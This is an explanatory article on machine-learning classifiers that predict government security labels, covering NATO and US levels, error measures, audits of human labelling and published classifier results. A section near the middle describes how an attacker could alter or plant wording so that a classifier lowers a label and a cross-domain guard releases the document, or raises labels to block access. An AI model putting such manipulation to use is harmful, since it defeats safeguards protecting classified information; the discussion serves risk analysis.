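# Wrong security labels from document classifiers: unauthorised disclosure and over-restriction

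## What is a security label, and how does a machine assign one?

A security label is the marking on a document that states how sensitive its contents are, and so decides who may read it. Governments and military alliances label everything from war plans to staff memos, and people have traditionally done this by hand, one document at a time. Since at least 2010 researchers have also built machine-learning models that read a document's text and predict its label. The technical name for such a model is a classifier. (Security officials use the same word for a person who marks documents. To keep the two apart, a person who assigns or checks labels is here a reviewer.)

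A classifier can assign a label lower or higher than the content requires. The first error, under-classification, risks unauthorised disclosure, in which classified information reaches someone with no right to it. The second, over-classification, keeps out people entitled to read the document. A model that rarely makes one error may still make the other often.

### The levels, and who may read what

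NATO uses five labels. The table lists them from most to least sensitive, beside their nearest US counterparts and the test that US officials apply.

| NATO label | Nearest US label | US test: what officials expect from unauthorised disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| COSMIC TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET | exceptionally grave damage to national security |
| NATO SECRET | SECRET | serious damage |
| NATO CONFIDENTIAL | CONFIDENTIAL | damage |
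| NATO RESTRICTED | none | none |
| NATO UNCLASSIFIED | UNCLASSIFIED | no damage that would justify classification |

*Classified National Security Information*, or Executive Order 13526 (Obama, 2009), defines the US levels. Each level is in effect a forecast of harm, and the official who assigns it must be able to identify or describe the damage. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one who has significant doubt between two levels must choose the lower. The order was still in force in September 2025, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the US system, issued guidance to agencies on its requirements (ISOO, 2025).

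The lowest NATO label, NATO UNCLASSIFIED, is easy to misread as "public". Under NATO's (2002) policy for non-classified information, it is a marking, not a security classification, but only people and bodies that need the information for official NATO purposes may have it. The originator can narrow the audience further, as with NATO UNCLASSIFIED-MEDICAL for medical reports on personnel. Information that NATO has approved for public release carries no marking, so a classifier with these five outputs has no output that means "safe to publish".

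A security label limits who may read a document. Readers need a security clearance at or above the label's level. A clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see material up to a given level. Readers also need a "need to know", which means that the information is necessary for an authorised task. US readers must sign a nondisclosure agreement as well. An officer with a TOP SECRET clearance may therefore have no right to open a SECRET file on somebody else's programme. A wrong label changes the clearance a reader needs. If a US document is wrongly labelled UNCLASSIFIED, the need-to-know requirement for classified information no longer applies either.

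### How people arrive at a label

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. In the United States, only the President, the Vice President, designated agency heads and officials with written authority may make this decision. Derivative classification applies existing decisions. Someone who paraphrases or summarises classified material carries the source's marking into the new document, or follows a classification guide, which lists the protected elements of one subject and gives the classification level and duration for each.

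For example, a classification guide for a radar might list the radar's existence as UNCLASSIFIED, its maximum range as SECRET and its vulnerability to jamming as TOP SECRET. An engineer writing a test report on that radar does not need original classification authority. She looks up each fact in the guide and marks it at the level listed there.

A classifier's task is closer to the engineer's than to the original official's, since it extends old decisions to new text. But the resemblance is loose, because a typical classifier has no guide and doesn't explain what damage disclosure would cause. It uses only past documents and the labels that people gave them.

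US agencies must also mark which portions of a document are classified and at what level. The label of the whole then follows from its parts, and Bass, Albanese and Zampieri, in *DISC*, a 2024 paper that presents a public dataset for training classifiers, wrote the relation down formally. If $\delta(d)$ is the label of document $d$ and $\delta(p_j)$ the label of its $j$-th paragraph, then

$$\delta(d) \ge \max_j \delta(p_j)$$

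One SECRET paragraph in a twenty-page report makes the whole report at least SECRET, whatever the other pages contain. The report's label can also be higher than that of any single paragraph, because facts that are harmless separately can be sensitive together. For example, a hundred fuel deliveries may each be unclassified, but a list of all of them could show where a squadron is about to move. Under the US order, officials may classify such a compilation if it reveals an association that the separate items do not.

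The order softens this rule by requiring people to put a small classified portion in a separate addendum whenever practicable, so that the rest can circulate at a lower level. For a classifier, the rule is awkward because nearly all the words in that twenty-page report could come from an unclassified one. Many language models also accept only a few hundred words at a time. If developers feed in only the opening of each document, the model never receives a sensitive paragraph on page fourteen. They can instead score every piece separately and keep the highest result, which follows the maximum in the formula but misses secrets that arise only when pieces combine.

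### How a classifier learns and chooses

Training starts from documents that already have labels. Software breaks each text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns the tokens into numbers. The model combines these numbers using a large set of adjustable weights and produces one score for each possible label. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

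$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The training program compares these probabilities with the document's actual label. It computes a penalty, usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the correct label. The penalty is close to zero when $p$ is near one and grows as $p$ shrinks. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection, often several times. Finally, developers test the model on labelled documents that they held back from training.

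BERT, a language model Google researchers released in 2018, learned general patterns of English by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. Developers turn it into a classifier by adding a layer that outputs a score for each label and training it further on labelled documents. This takes far fewer examples than training a model from scratch.

Suppose a trained model with three labels gives a new document the scores 0 for UNCLASSIFIED, 1.2 for CONFIDENTIAL and 1.0 for SECRET. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities of about 14%, 47% and 39%. The usual rule is to pick the most probable label, so the output is CONFIDENTIAL. A user who sees only that label cannot tell that the model gave SECRET a probability of about 39%.

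Standard training also treats the labels as unordered categories, even though security levels are ranked. The penalty depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct label. For a SECRET document, the penalty is therefore the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on CONFIDENTIAL, one level too low, or on UNCLASSIFIED, two levels too low.

The model learns from example documents, which are unusual because researchers can't share current secrets and so mostly use declassified or leaked papers. Bass and colleagues started from 2,459 declassified US documents on Afghanistan, China and the Philippines, and treated each document's original label as the correct one. They describe an earlier project by Alzhrani and colleagues (2016) that used leaked diplomatic cables from four US embassies, with each paragraph labelled separately, 21,718 as UNCLASSIFIED and 9,291 as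 SECRET.

Declassified documents have several weaknesses as training data. Each has had at least two correct labels, its original one and UNCLASSIFIED, with the same words on the page under both. Bass and colleagues also left out documents with redacted passages, so the training text lacks the material in those documents that officials still considered too sensitive to release. According to the Congressional Research Service's legal overview *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), US classification standards also tend to change when a new administration takes over, sometimes dramatically. A collection that spans several decades therefore probably mixes several standards.

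Old files are often scanned images, and the software that converts them to text can misread letters. In one example from Bass and colleagues, the software produced "besic TOW missiles". An automatic spelling corrector fixed "besic" but changed "TOW", the name of an anti-tank missile, to "OW", damaging the word most likely to matter for the label. Scanned pages also often have the original label stamped at the top and bottom. Unless researchers remove these stamps, a model can score well by reading them.

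### Counting the errors in each direction

A confusion matrix is a table that counts, for each true label, how often the classifier predicted each label. The invented example below covers 300 documents, 100 at each of three levels.

| True label | Predicted UNCLASSIFIED | Predicted CONFIDENTIAL | Predicted SECRET |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNCLASSIFIED | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| CONFIDENTIAL | 12 | 80 | 8 |
| SECRET | 3 | 17 | 80 |

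The correct predictions lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right and total 90 + 80 + 80 = 250. The 12 + 3 + 17 = 32 documents below the diagonal are under-classified, meaning their predicted label was too low. The 8 + 2 + 8 = 18 documents above it are over-classified.

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, here 250 out of 300, or 83.3%. A second invented classifier that makes the opposite mistakes, with 18 labels too low and 32 too high, has the same accuracy. Accuracy alone therefore gives no basis for choosing between the two, although the first would expose nearly twice as many documents. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far a wrong label is from the correct one. Each of the three SECRET documents that the first classifier labelled UNCLASSIFIED lowers its accuracy by the same amount as each of the 17 that it labelled CONFIDENTIAL.

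Studies often reduce the matrix to two rates. The false negative rate is the share of sensitive documents that the classifier treats as less sensitive or not sensitive, and the false positive rate is the share of non-sensitive documents that it treats as sensitive. Both depend on how a study defines "sensitive", so a rate given without its definition is almost useless for comparing classifiers. If "sensitive" means anything above UNCLASSIFIED, and a miss means a prediction of UNCLASSIFIED, the table gives a false negative rate of 15 in 200, or 7.5%, and a false positive rate of 10%. If only SECRET documents count as sensitive, the same predictions give rates of 20% and 5% respectively.

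### Where a prediction takes effect

The most modest use is to suggest a marking while someone is writing, which the writer can overrule. Lawrence reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) that the Pentagon began a pilot in October 2026 that includes classification support of this general kind. Existing US rules fit this use fairly well because every derivative marking has to identify the person who applied it, so on a plain reading the prediction is only advice.

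A predicted label has more effect in a cross-domain guard, which decides whether a document may pass from a more restricted network to a less restricted one. If the guard acts on the label without human review, it releases documents labelled too low and holds back those labelled too high. Data-loss prevention software works in a similar way, inspecting an organisation's outgoing emails, uploads and copies to portable drives and blocking those that seem to contain protected material. Senders tend to notice when it wrongly blocks a message, but protected material that it misses can leave without anyone noticing.

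In declassification review, officials go through old classified records to decide which ones they can release. A classifier can sort these into records that look safe to release and records that need close reading. To do this, it has to judge whether the text still needs protection today, but a model trained only on original labels has learned to predict what label the text deserved when it was written.

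In all these settings, protection can fail even when the label is right, because another program ignores it. In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an AI assistant for office documents and email, let it summarise messages in users' Sent and Draft folders despite "confidential" labels that should have kept it out. According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. A confusion matrix would count those labels as correct, and a better classifier would not have prevented the fault.

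## What harm follows when a label is too low or too high?

A wrong label causes harm because staff and software apply the handling rules for that level without judging the contents again. In the United States, according to CRS, an authorised courier must keep a TOP SECRET document under constant control between secure buildings, whereas offices may post SECRET and CONFIDENTIAL documents. Portugal requires a clearance only for CONFIDENTIAL and above, and lets staff keep RESTRICTED papers in areas with no compulsory access control, according to the preprint *Classification Errors in Critical Information Systems* (2026). Labelling a CONFIDENTIAL document RESTRICTED can therefore leave it in an area without access control, and labelling a SECRET document TOP SECRET can delay it until a courier is available.

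### When the label is too low

A label that is too low first lets more people open the document without breaking any rule. In the preprint's hypothetical example, an officer marks a report on military vulnerabilities CONFIDENTIAL when it needed a higher level. Everyone with a CONFIDENTIAL clearance and a plausible reason to read the report becomes, in effect, an insider. The report can then move onto a less protected network, and from there to a contractor or the public. Every recipient can make copies. If the office later raises the label, it can recall only the copies it knows about.

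A disclosure caused by a label that is too low is also hard to notice, because a reader who sees UNCLASSIFIED at the top of a page has no reason to report anything. US rules require anyone who learns of a possible compromise to report it. The agency must then investigate, estimate the damage and tell other agencies or foreign governments whose information is involved.

This happened at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The preprint takes the case from a 1979 report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO (now the Government Accountability Office). In 1971, the agency that later became the US Department of Energy began reviewing all the classified documents in its inactive files. By 1976, reviewers had examined about 2.8 million documents and declassified about 1.5 million. Normal procedure required two reviewers per document, but this programme used one, and in some cases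 the person who made the final decision was not an expert in the subject. In early 1973, one review covered 388,092 documents in 33 days, or nearly 12,000 a day.

In May 1978, a visitor to the public section of the Los Alamos library found papers containing weapons information and told officials. Staff rechecked about 2,000 reports and found 104, or 5%, that should have stayed classified. The visitor returned and found more papers, this time with information on weapon design. Nobody had kept a record of who had read or copied the documents. In May 1979, the Department of Energy told all holders of the declassified papers not to disclose any of them until a classification specialist had checked them.

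The label's role in this disclosure is unusually clear, because the visitor stole nothing and tricked nobody. The papers were on open shelves because a reviewer had declared them unclassified. The damage is much less clear. Without records of who had read the papers, nobody could establish whether a foreign government had also used the library. The 5% figure comes from staff rechecking reports in one place after a warning, so it does not apply to all 1.5 million documents.

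### When the label is too high

A label that is too high keeps a document from people who need it. Some lack the clearance, and others have the clearance but not a terminal on the right network. The US military keeps separate networks for SECRET material and for its most sensitive intelligence. If someone marks a SECRET report TOP SECRET, a planner at a headquarters with only the SECRET network can't open it and may never learn that it exists.

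Allies can lose access even when the classification level is right. NOFORN, a US marking that means "not releasable to foreign nationals", excludes every coalition partner, whatever clearances its officers hold. In January 2014, Jeffrey Shaw wrote in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* that the American tendency to classify information was a major impediment to working with international partners. This is an informed opinion, but he does not count the operations that were harmed.

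Over-restriction also costs money. Every file unnecessarily labelled SECRET takes up approved storage, and every new reader needs a clearance. The DoD Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013) cites a 2006 GAO warning that misclassification could cost the United States millions of dollars in avoidable administration. That estimate doesn't separate labels that were too high from those that were too low.

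People who can't get information through the official system in time may also send it some other way. After Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the messaging app Signal for official business, the DoD Inspector General (2025) concluded that sending nonpublic information through Signal from a personal phone risked a compromise that could harm personnel and missions. The inquiry is good evidence of the channel's risks, but not evidence that an excessive label led anyone to use it.

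The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 are the gravest case that officials connect with over-classification. According to Courthouse News, the 9/11 Commission found that agencies had hoarded intelligence and that this had contributed to the attacks. Congress responded in 2010 with the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which ordered the inspectors general of federal agencies (their internal watchdogs) to audit how staff classify documents.

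Over-classification was only part of the problem. The Commission also objected to excessive compartmentalisation, which means confining information to named groups even among people with the right clearance. An agency can withhold a document even when its label is correct. The Commission's finding is therefore strong evidence that withholding information can lead to deaths, but much weaker evidence about what lower labels would have changed.

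The Information Security Oversight Office's 2006 *Audit Report on Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* found that ten unrelated agency efforts since 1995 had removed at least 25,315 publicly available records from the shelves of the US National Archives. Some of those records may well have needed protection, but the auditors also found that agencies had deliberately treated harmless Cold War papers as classified to conceal other, more sensitive material. The change of status directly caused the loss of access, though the people who lost it were mostly historians and other members of the public, and no operation depended on the records.

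People made all of these decisions, and no well-documented public case involves a machine-learning classifier whose wrong label exposed a secret or kept a document from someone who needed it. The nearest parallels come from much simpler software. In 2013 the DoD Inspector General described a template that automatically marked its contents SECRET, although the document contained "nothing significant to report". Email programs added to the problem by offering a default marking that users could accept without thinking. Unlike a tired official, who mislabels some documents, a faulty program can mislabel all of them. At the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates US intelligence satellites, a marking tool put an incorrect line about declassification into every classified document that staff created with it after 3 April 2013.

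### How often people get labels wrong

US agencies reported 39,240 original classification decisions in fiscal year 2016 and 55,206,368 derivative ones, according to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017). That is about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one, so nearly every label comes from somebody applying an earlier decision. If those people chose the wrong level 1% of the time, they would produce about 550,000 wrong labels a year.

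The NRO Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the National Reconnaissance Office Classification Management under Public Law 111-258* (2013) found errors in 114 of 134 documents, or 85%. This figure mostly counts paperwork errors rather than wrong labels.

The sample contained 62 classification guides and 72 derivatively classified documents. All but one of the guides had errors. The most common error, found 45 times, was using the wrong form of classification block, the box that identifies who classified a document, on what authority and for how long. In 44 cases the duration was wrong, and in 26 someone without original classification authority had classified the guide. Of the derivative documents, 53 had errors, including 30 that had no classification block.

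Over-classification was evident in 4 guides and 16 derivative documents, or 20 of 134 (15%). Under-classification appears only in a list of miscellaneous faults, without a separate count.

Even the 15% figure needs careful interpretation, because the inspectors' examples came from comparing a whole document's marking with the markings on its paragraphs. If the cover was marked TOP SECRET and no paragraph was, they counted the document as over-classified. This method can detect inconsistent markings, but not a paragraph whose own marking is too high. It could also wrongly count a legitimate compilation of individually harmless facts as over-classified. Some of the excess was in markings such as NOFORN, which restrict who can read a document without changing its classification level.

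The NRO's security office rejected the findings. It complained that it had less than three days to respond to a four-month evaluation, and called some statements exaggerated and misleading. The inspectors acknowledged that they had chosen the sample by judgement, from two of the agency's directorates.

Other audits also found that faulty paperwork was more common than wrong levels. In 2013, the Defense Department's inspectors found discrepancies in 70% of 220 classified documents and an error in every email they checked, but they judged 23 documents, about 10%, to be misclassified or over-classified. In an earlier review of 111 documents from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the GAO found marking errors in 83% and questioned the classification decision in 26%, according to Nextgov's *GAO criticizes DOD classification program* (2006). The most recent figures are in the Information Security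 Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The office's inspectors checked 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors in 34%. The most common error was citing "multiple sources" without listing them.

| Audit | Classified documents checked | Any error | Level wrong or in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nextgov, reporting the GAO's 2006 review | 111 | 83% | 26% questioned |
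| NRO Office of Inspector General, 2013 | 134 | 85% | 15% over-classified |
| DoD Inspector General, 2013 | 220 | 70% | about 10% misclassified or over-classified |
| Information Security Oversight Office, fiscal year 2024 | 161 | 34% | no separate count |

The fall from 85% to 34% does not show a trend, because the audits covered different agencies, and four of the five that inspectors visited in fiscal year 2024 mainly used other agencies' secrets and produced few of their own. The last column is the relevant one for comparing people with a classifier, since a classifier predicts the level and does not fill in the classification block. In these samples, people got the level wrong in roughly one document in ten to one in four. The Pentagon was still complaining of incorrect classifications after the audits, in the memo behind the October 2026 pilot.

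The inspectors drew all four samples from documents that already carried a classified marking, so the samples could not include a secret that somebody had wrongly left UNCLASSIFIED. These audits therefore provide a fair amount of evidence about labels that are too high, but almost none about the most dangerous of those that are too low.

Inspections may also understate over-classification. The Federation of American Scientists, in *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark*, objected that the Defense Department's inspectors had mainly examined how officials classify information and had hardly considered whether the information should be classified. An engineer can follow a classification guide exactly and still over-classify her report if the guide sets the level too high. The guides are often poor. In fiscal year 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office examined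 nine and found eight deficient, including two that did not give a level for each element of information.

This difference in what auditors look for probably explains why some audits, surprisingly, found no over-classification. A CIA spokesman told HuffPost (2014) that the agency's inspector general had found none in a sample of finished intelligence products. The intelligence community's inspector general later concluded that five agencies had kept nothing secret unnecessarily. Yet James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, had told the Senate in 2010 that the community tended to over-classify, according to Washington Examiner's *Clapper told Congress over-classification in 2010 is problem* (2015).

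There is better evidence about which level people choose when they are unsure. More than 60% of the derivative classifiers whom the DoD Inspector General questioned in 2013 had seen similar information classified at different levels. Most of them chose the higher level for their own documents, which the inspectors described as a better-safe-than-sorry approach. The executive order requires the lower level when doubt is significant. A model trained on these people's documents would learn to treat the higher level as correct. Derivative classifiers' training seems to have improved since then. Nine of 13 inspectors general had concerns about it in 2013, and three did in 2016, according to CIGIE (2019), the council of federal inspectors general. Those counts don't show whether the labels became more accurate.

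### Is a label that is too low always worse?

Many people who handle secrets assume that a label that is too low does more harm than one that is too high, and there is a serious case for this view. Officials can lower a label that is too high, but they can't make a weapon design secret again once an adversary has seen it. According to the preprint on classification errors, under-classification can have the more serious consequences. Nextgov's *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds* (2022) reported that the Defense Department's inspector general, in an audit of classification guides, associated over-classification with poor insight into defence programmes and under-classification with disclosures that inform hostile actors.

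The US levels have the same emphasis, because they are based only on the damage from disclosure, not the damage from withholding. Personal incentives probably reinforce this, since an official may face an inquiry if a document leaks but will usually hear nothing if it never reaches an ally.

But this is not always true, because the harm depends on what the document contains and how soon someone needs it. If an intelligence officer learns that an ambush awaits a convoy in two hours, and marks the warning one level too high for the convoy's commander to read, correcting the label the next morning will be too late. The SECRET template with nothing to report is the opposite case. If someone had marked it UNCLASSIFIED, an enemy who obtained it would have learned very little.

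Official policy doesn't assume that a label that is too low is always worse than one that is too high. The executive order requires the lower level when there is significant doubt, which would be reckless if too low were always the worse mistake. Official guidance also tells people making original classification decisions to consider whether over-classification would hinder units that need the information. The NRO's inspectors wrote that with either error "mission, resources, and possibly lives are at risk".

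The claim seems right for a narrow class of documents, such as nuclear weapon designs, whose disclosure could do lasting damage and which few people urgently need to read. It is often wrong for a warning that is useful only for a short time. Any numerical weights given to the two errors must therefore depend on what the document is for.

### Can too much secrecy cause leaks?

Critics of the US system argue that over-classification causes the disclosures it is supposed to prevent. If that were right, raising every doubtful label would eventually expose more secrets, so an organisation could not simply accept more over-restriction in return for fewer disclosures.

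The usual argument is that people who see SECRET on lunch menus and empty reports (the menus are an invented example) lose respect for the label and then handle real secrets carelessly. The preprint applies this argument to Los Alamos, where it suggests that chronic over-classification had dulled reviewers' sense of what mattered, but it offers no measurements of how reviewers regarded markings. In August 2025, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office made a related claim in a letter to the President, writing that overclassification, fragmented infrastructure and poor access to information erode public trust and endanger national security. The letter gives no figures on leaks to support the claim.

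Los Alamos better fits a less psychological version of the argument. Reviewers hurried because there were so many documents, and they missed weapons information as a result. If fewer documents had been marked classified, reviewers might have had time to read the dangerous ones. But the volume didn't make it necessary to drop the second reviewer. Many of the documents may also have been correctly labelled when they were new and stopped needing protection only later.

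Putting high labels on ordinary working papers may also lead to disclosure, because the staff who use them then need high clearances. This means more people are cleared for the real secrets at the same level. Need-to-know rules are supposed to limit their access, with varying success. The argument is plausible, but it needs evidence that those extra clearance holders leaked something.

Those who defend cautious labelling have more concrete examples, because a document labelled too low and then found on a public shelf leaves visible evidence. They can also cite the inspectors who found no over-classification at the CIA, though that finding has the weakness common to these compliance audits. Examples of harm from low labels don't show that raising labels across the board reduces leaks. A proper test would compare the number of security breaches in offices that do similar work but over-classify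 at different rates. Without such a test, the claim that excessive secrecy leads to leaks is a reasonable suspicion supported by one suggestive case.

### Why an attacker might want either error

Security specialists distinguish between confidentiality (keeping information from the wrong people) and availability (ensuring the right people can get it when they need it). Someone who tampers with a document to change its predicted label could be attacking either.

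An attacker who wants secret information benefits from a lower label. Someone who can edit a document can usually read it already, but a lower label gives him a way to move it out of the protected network. If a cross-domain guard relies on the classifier's label, the transfer will look normal in the log. An outsider might also plant altered wording in a template or shared source and wait for someone else's report to receive a lower label.

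An attacker can raise a document's label to keep it from other people. He learns no secret this way, and may not want to. Delaying a coalition's supply schedule for six hours, or keeping a warning from the one allied unit that lacks the clearance, could help an enemy as much as reading the document. Raising many labels at once might do more harm, since staff facing a queue of blocked messages would have a reason to switch off or bypass the guard.

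An insider might manipulate a classifier to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to prevent embarrassment. The executive order forbids officials to classify information for these reasons, but a manipulated classifier would let someone do so without signing the decision. The DoD Inspector General found no sign in 2013 that over-classification in the Defense Department had served these purposes. Still, an attack that raises labels would be easy to mistake for ordinary caution, because reviewers already expect their colleagues to set labels too high.

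## How often do classifiers err when nobody interferes, and in which direction?

The most favourable detailed results of 2026 come from Sariçiçek and Dener (2026) at Gazi University in Ankara. In *SACHN-DeBERTa-v3-Large*, they reported 96.12% accuracy on one collection of US diplomatic papers and 92.11% on another, using a classifier built on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT.

The first collection holds 9,005 diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published, labelled UNCLASSIFIED, CONFIDENTIAL or SECRET. The second holds 24,706 records from *Foreign Relations of the United States* (FRUS), the State Department's official documentary history. They date from the Kennedy to the Reagan administration and include TOP SECRET papers. The researchers trained the model on 80% of each collection, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the remaining 10%.

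On the 901 test cables, the predictions came out like this:

| True label | Predicted UNCLASSIFIED | Predicted CONFIDENTIAL | Predicted SECRET |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNCLASSIFIED | 525 | 6 | 0 |
| CONFIDENTIAL | 11 | 290 | 3 |
| SECRET | 0 | 15 | 51 |

Of the 35 errors, 26 were too low and 9 too high. On the 2,407 FRUS test records the balance tipped the other way, with 81 labels too low and 109 too high:

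| True label | Predicted UNCLASSIFIED | Predicted CONFIDENTIAL | Predicted SECRET | Predicted TOP SECRET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNCLASSIFIED | 191 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| CONFIDENTIAL | 10 | 482 | 55 | 0 |
| SECRET | 4 | 27 | 1,249 | 33 |
| TOP SECRET | 1 | 0 | 39 | 295 |

The same design therefore leaned towards disclosure on one collection and slightly towards over-restriction on the other. The most likely reason is the mix of labels. When a document could fit either of two labels, a model will usually be right more often by choosing the more common one. UNCLASSIFIED made up 59% of the test cables and SECRET only 7%, so the model tended to label doubtful cables too low. In the FRUS test set, 55% of the records were SECRET, and 101 of the 190 errors were records wrongly labelled SECRET, most of which were actually CONFIDENTIAL, the level below.

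Nearly all the errors were one level off. The exceptions were 16 FRUS records, including one TOP SECRET record that the model labelled UNCLASSIFIED. A cross-domain guard that relied on these labels and released only unclassified material would have wrongly released 11 of the 370 classified cables (3.0%) and 15 of the 2,195 classified FRUS records (0.7%). It would also have held back 1.1% of the unclassified cables and 9.9% of the unclassified FRUS records.

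### The most sensitive documents

Accuracy is a poor guide to how a classifier treats a rare label. Two other measures help. Recall is the share of documents with a given true label that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its predictions of that label that are correct. On the cables, the Gazi model found 51 of 66 SECRET documents, a recall of 77.3%. It predicted SECRET 54 times and was right 51 times, a precision of 94.4%. The F1 score combines the two:

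$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For SECRET cables this gives 85.0%. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so the 66 SECRET cables count as much as the 531 UNCLASSIFIED ones. The model's macro F1 on the cables was 92.57%, lower than its accuracy because the model did worst on the rarest label.

The gap can be much wider. Sariçiçek and Dener also tested an older method that relies on word and character patterns. It reached 86.12% accuracy on the cables but found only 15% of the SECRET ones. A buyer who saw only the accuracy might have installed a system that gives about 85% of secrets a lower label.

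In September 2025, Gelbard and Hamilton published *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. It tested classifiers on the declassified US documents that Bass and colleagues had assembled. The best model, again DeBERTa, had a macro F1 of 0.75 and correctly identified just over 70% of the TOP SECRET documents. Traditional methods had similar overall accuracy but identified fewer TOP SECRET documents.

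There is no label above TOP SECRET, so every TOP SECRET document that the model missed got a label that was too low. If an office ran 100 such documents through a model with 70% recall, 30 would come out with less protection than their original label gave them. Like accuracy, recall doesn't measure how far they fell. (At the bottom of the scale the reverse holds, and every error on an UNCLASSIFIED document is over-classification.)

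These percentages also rest on few documents. The Gazi cable test had no TOP SECRET documents and only 66 SECRET ones. Each SECRET cable therefore moves recall by 1.5 percentage points, and with sampling error the true figure could be anywhere from about 66% to 86%. Gelbard and Hamilton warn that limited training data constrains their conclusions.

One remedy is to make rare documents count for more during training. On the cables, Sariçiçek and Dener used focal loss, which multiplies the usual penalty of $-\log p$ by $(1-p)^2$. An easy document, whose correct label gets a probability of $p = 0.9$, keeps 1% of its penalty, while a hard one with $p = 0.1$ keeps 81%. They credit focal loss with raising SECRET recall from 15% to 77%. But the two figures come from different models, so we can't tell how much of the rise is due to focal loss and how much to DeBERTa.

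### Reasons to doubt the 96%

The Gazi figures deserve more caution than their precision suggests. The researchers trained the model three times from different random starting points and averaged the three sets of probabilities. Each run had a score on the validation documents (the 10% used for tuning) and another on the test documents. The macro F1 scores, in percent, were:

| Training run | Cables, validation | Cables, test | FRUS, validation | FRUS, test |
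|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80.33 | 77.27 | 69.78 | 67.08 |
| Second | 76.61 | 96.22 | 69.90 | 92.07 |
| Third | 80.61 | 91.43 | 66.80 | 93.27 |

The validation and test sets were each a random tenth of the same collection, so their scores should be close. If anything, the validation score should be a little higher, because the researchers used validation results to choose which version of the model to keep. The first run fits that pattern. It is very odd that the other two scored between 11 and 26 points higher on the test set than on the validation set.

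Sariçiçek and Dener treat the first run as the faulty one and suggest that its training got stuck at a poor solution. That might explain a low test score, but not why the other two runs did so much better on one random tenth than on another. Redrawing the training documents for the second and third runs while keeping the test set fixed would explain the difference, because those runs would then have trained on many of the documents they were later tested on. This is only a suspicion, since the paper describes the test set as unseen and nothing in it proves otherwise.

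Until someone repeats the experiment, the first run is the safer guide. Its accuracy was 87.46% on the cables and 70.84% on FRUS, less than two percentage points above the older word-pattern method (86.12% and 69.03%). At that accuracy, the classifier would make about 113 errors on the cables instead of 35, and about 700 on FRUS instead of 190. The paper gives no confusion matrix for that run, so we don't know the direction of the extra errors.

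### Sensitive or not

A result in the high 80s would also agree better with other work. Researchers attacked a classifier trained on declassified NATO documents, which had a baseline accuracy of 87.2%. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on 16,000 leaked US cables and reported accuracies between 83.91% and 89.14%, even though it used only two labels, sensitive and non-sensitive.

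BERT did best, finding 86.66% of the 8,387 sensitive cables, and 92.21% of the cables it flagged were sensitive. At those rates, it missed about 1,120 sensitive cables and wrongly flagged about 610 others, giving a false negative rate of 13% and a false positive rate of 8%.

Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as independent evidence, produced about 1,430 false alarms, more than twice as many as BERT, but missed almost the same number of sensitive cables, about 1,140. All six models missed between 13% and 14% of them. On this evidence, a better language model reduces over-restriction much more than it reduces disclosure.

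It isn't clear why. Perhaps every model misses the same thousand or so cables, either because their text gives no hint of sensitivity or because they were wrongly labelled sensitive. Comparing the cables each model missed would help to settle this, but the paper has no such comparison. Its text and results table also disagree about how far BERT was ahead of the next model. Length may have helped the models, since the typical sensitive cable was about four times as long as the typical non-sensitive one (276 words against 64). Zainab and colleagues say that a test using length alone did much worse, but they don't give its score.

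The number of errors in each direction also depends on what share of the documents is classified. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, used nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s, far more than any of the later studies. Their algorithms could find 90% of the classified cables with a false positive rate under 11%. Suppose a guard misses 10% of classified documents and wrongly stops 11% of unclassified ones. If it handles 10,000 documents, of which 500 are classified, it will miss 50 classified documents and wrongly stop 1,045 unclassified ones. If 9,500 are classified, the same guard will miss 950 and wrongly stop 55.

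### Earlier experiments

In *Security classification using automated learning (SCALE)*, Brown and Charlebois (2010) of Canada's defence research agency published what were, as far as they knew, the first accuracy figures for this task. They used hundreds of papers from the Digital National Security Archive, a collection of declassified US records. Their system was about 80% accurate. When they let it leave doubtful documents unlabelled, accuracy on the rest rose above 90%.

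A Norwegian group studied the problem in 2015 using the same archive, with a view to exchanging information between networks. According to Sariçiçek and Dener's survey, the group compared ten methods in 2016 and exceeded 90% accuracy on 2,884 documents. That study used only two labels, and the group had removed explicit security keywords first.

Classifiers were less accurate on NATO's own files. The same survey describes a 2017 study by Richter and Wrona of more than 30,000 historical NATO documents at three levels. Their best method, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was right 80% of the time. A year later, Richter, Street and Lenk trained a neural network on a balanced selection of old NATO documents and improved accuracy by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 over a random forest. That factor applies to their own selection, so it can't meaningfully be multiplied by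 the earlier 80%.

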